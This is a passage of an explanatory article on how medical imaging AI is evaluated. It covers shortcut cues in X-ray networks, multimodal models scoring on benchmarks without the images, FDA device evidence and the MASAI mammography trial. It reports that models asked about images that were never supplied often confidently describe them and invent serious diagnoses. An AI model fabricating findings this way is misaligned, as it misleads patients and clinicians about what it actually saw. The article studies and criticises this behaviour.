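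DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared on images from other hospitals, and they argue that some of the rest could also come from shortcuts. For example, the networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a cue and still pass external validation. This is a good reason not to rely on external validation alone, although the experiment doesn't show how much the networks used such cues. Another analysis suggested that networks can also learn the cloudiness in the lungs that radiologists look for.

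A model can also lose accuracy within its own institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, with X-rays that covered a longer part of the pandemic.

Developers who lack outside data often test a model on their own images with the brightness or contrast changed. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) argues that this can make a model look more robust than it is. The paper instead uses generated images that imitate a different scanner or a patient of the other sex. On chest X-rays and mammograms, tests with these images predicted performance on real outside data substantially better than the brightness and contrast changes did.

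### Medical questions without the pictures

The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks each did one narrow task, while large multimodal models accept text and images and can answer questions about almost any medical picture. Researchers often test these models on multiple-choice questions that combine a short case description with a scan or photograph.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft Research, tested six such models on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. They asked each question with and without its picture. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

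| Model | NEJM, with and without picture | JAMA, with and without picture | 175 questions that need the picture, with and without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 80.9, 67.6 | 86.6, 82.9 | 66.3, 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0, 65.0 | 84.8, 74.9 | 67.4, 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9, 67.0 | 84.8, 82.7 | 61.7, 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9, 66.5 | 80.5, 78.4 | 58.9, 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9, 37.3 | 69.9, 68.9 | 46.3, 3.4 |

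Guessing would give 20% on the 175 questions, but GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the pictures because it often refused to answer. Refusing would be the right response in a clinic, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake, so models that guess score higher.

The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without pictures.

### What the text contributes

A model can answer a medical question without the picture and still be reasoning soundly. A doctor who reads about a young child with a barking cough will suspect croup before looking at an X-ray. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged the JAMA questions mostly solvable from the text, so it is unsurprising that GPT-5's score on them fell only slightly without the images. For the same reason, its 86.6% on those questions is not evidence that it can read medical images.

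*ModaLens* (2026) tested a model that had both a chest X-ray and the written report on it. Removing the X-ray lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, while removing the report lowered it by 15.8. The report already described what a radiologist had seen, so relying on it was reasonable.

Medical information in the question text does not explain how GPT-5 got 37.7% of the 175 NEJM questions right without pictures. Many of the questions asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, the score without pictures fell to 20%, exactly what guessing would give. If the questions had contained useful medical information, unrelated wrong options should have made the right answer easier to find. GPT-5 had probably used patterns in the original options or seen the published questions during training. With pictures, the same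 change raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%.

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options, which lowered GPT-5's score without pictures from 37.7% to 32.0%. They take this as evidence that the model relied on the position of the answers. But the drop was 10 questions out of 175, and shuffling raised the score with pictures by 8 questions, so chance could explain much of the drop.

GPT-5's scores on these questions also show that it used the pictures. With only the text and answer options, it scored about 18 points above guessing, and adding the pictures raised its score by another 28.6 points. Its score with pictures therefore overstates its ability to read them, but most of its gain over guessing depended on them.

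### Pictures swapped to change the answer

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that the models rely on learned links between particular pictures and answers instead of combining the picture with the text.

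But GPT-5 must have used many of the new pictures. At least 83.3% of its original answers were wrong for the new pictures, so it would have scored at most 16.7% if it had ignored them and kept those answers. It scored 51.7%, so its answer changed to match the new picture in at least 35% of the questions. With only 40 questions, the 95% interval extends roughly 15 points either side of 51.7%.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder. Researchers can check how much this matters by also swapping in a different picture that leaves the answer unchanged. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), which tested eight freely downloadable systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For each question, they used one replacement X-ray with the same answer and one with the opposite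 answer.

Gemma-4-26B was the most accurate of the multimodal models. Of the questions it had originally got right, it got 22% wrong when the new X-ray had the same answer and 46% wrong when the new X-ray had the opposite answer. The unfamiliar picture caused some errors by itself, but Gemma also tended to keep its old answer when the picture contradicted it. Something similar could explain part of GPT-5's fall, though these models and questions were quite different.

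Some of the eight systems did not use the image properly. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, answered "yes" to every question. It scored 47.9% overall, while a medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%. In one group of questions the finding was always present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems.

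### Newer models

Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better even in their stress tests. On the 175 questions with pictures, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) also found that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at using images to refine its conclusions, but that it was not quite ready for independent clinical use.

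Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, repeated the test without images on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, using six benchmarks, three of them medical. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Asadi and colleagues say that in every case the models scored more points without images than the images added. But their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions:

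| Model | Without images | With images | Points added by images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor with images and lower without them. This suggests that the newer model gets more from the images, unless it refused to answer more often when they were missing.

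Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of these three models had answered correctly without images. Only 26% of MedXpertQA-MM remained, and Gemini 3 Pro's score with images fell to 52.3%. The method removes too much, because it also discards questions that a model got right by chance. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing randomly and independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. The remaining questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the images.

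Their strongest evidence against a particular benchmark comes from a small language model that cannot process images. They trained it on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The leading models may still use the X-rays, but a high score on ReXVQA is clearly poor evidence that a model can read them.

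Answering without an image is also dangerous. When Asadi and colleagues asked the models about images that had not been provided, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from these nonexistent images often included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could report a cancer instead of asking for the photograph again.

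In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 7,706 questions from six medical collections, including NEJM and JAMA. Thirteen versions of freely downloadable models averaged 62.6% with the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and evening out these differences lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Versions of GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, also scored much higher with the question text and options than with the options alone, even without the image.

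The size of the problem depends on the benchmark and the model. In *PathoJev* (2026), removing the images lowered a pathology model's accuracy on seven of eight benchmarks, by 7 to 36 points. On PathVQA, one of the eight, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 62.1%, while a larger version's fell only from 95.1% to 86.2%. The two versions scored almost the same with images, even though the larger one could answer most of the questions correctly without them.

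### Evidence for devices on the market

Hospitals mostly buy specialised imaging software, not general models such as GPT-5. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise this software, but authorised software has not always been tested on new patients in several hospitals.

In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 130 medical AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. They found that developers had tested 126 of the devices only retrospectively, on data that hospitals had already collected. The summaries for 93 devices reported no test at more than one site. A retrospective test can show that a model works on another hospital's images, but not how doctors will respond to its advice.

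A later review of 903 devices, by Windecker and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, found reports of clinical performance studies for 505. Only 41 of these were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before following new patients, and 12 were randomised. About three-quarters of the devices were for radiology. Public summaries can leave out studies that a company gave to the FDA or ran later, so these figures show how little evidence a hospital could find in the summaries and don't measure how many devices work badly.

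### A randomised trial of breast screening

The Swedish trial MASAI is an example of stronger evidence. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

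Radiologists using the software found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the standard group, and made 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. These include cancers that screening missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later.

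*The Lancet* published those results in 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the group with AI support and 93 in the standard group. Sensitivity was therefore 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI support and 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not unacceptably worse than the standard method.

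Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain the results. The trial also tested the software together with the radiologists who used it, whereas a test set of old mammograms could not have shown whether radiologists would become careless after seeing a low risk score. The evidence covers one product in one country's screening programme, with experienced radiologists making the final decisions. It does not yet show whether fewer women die of breast cancer.
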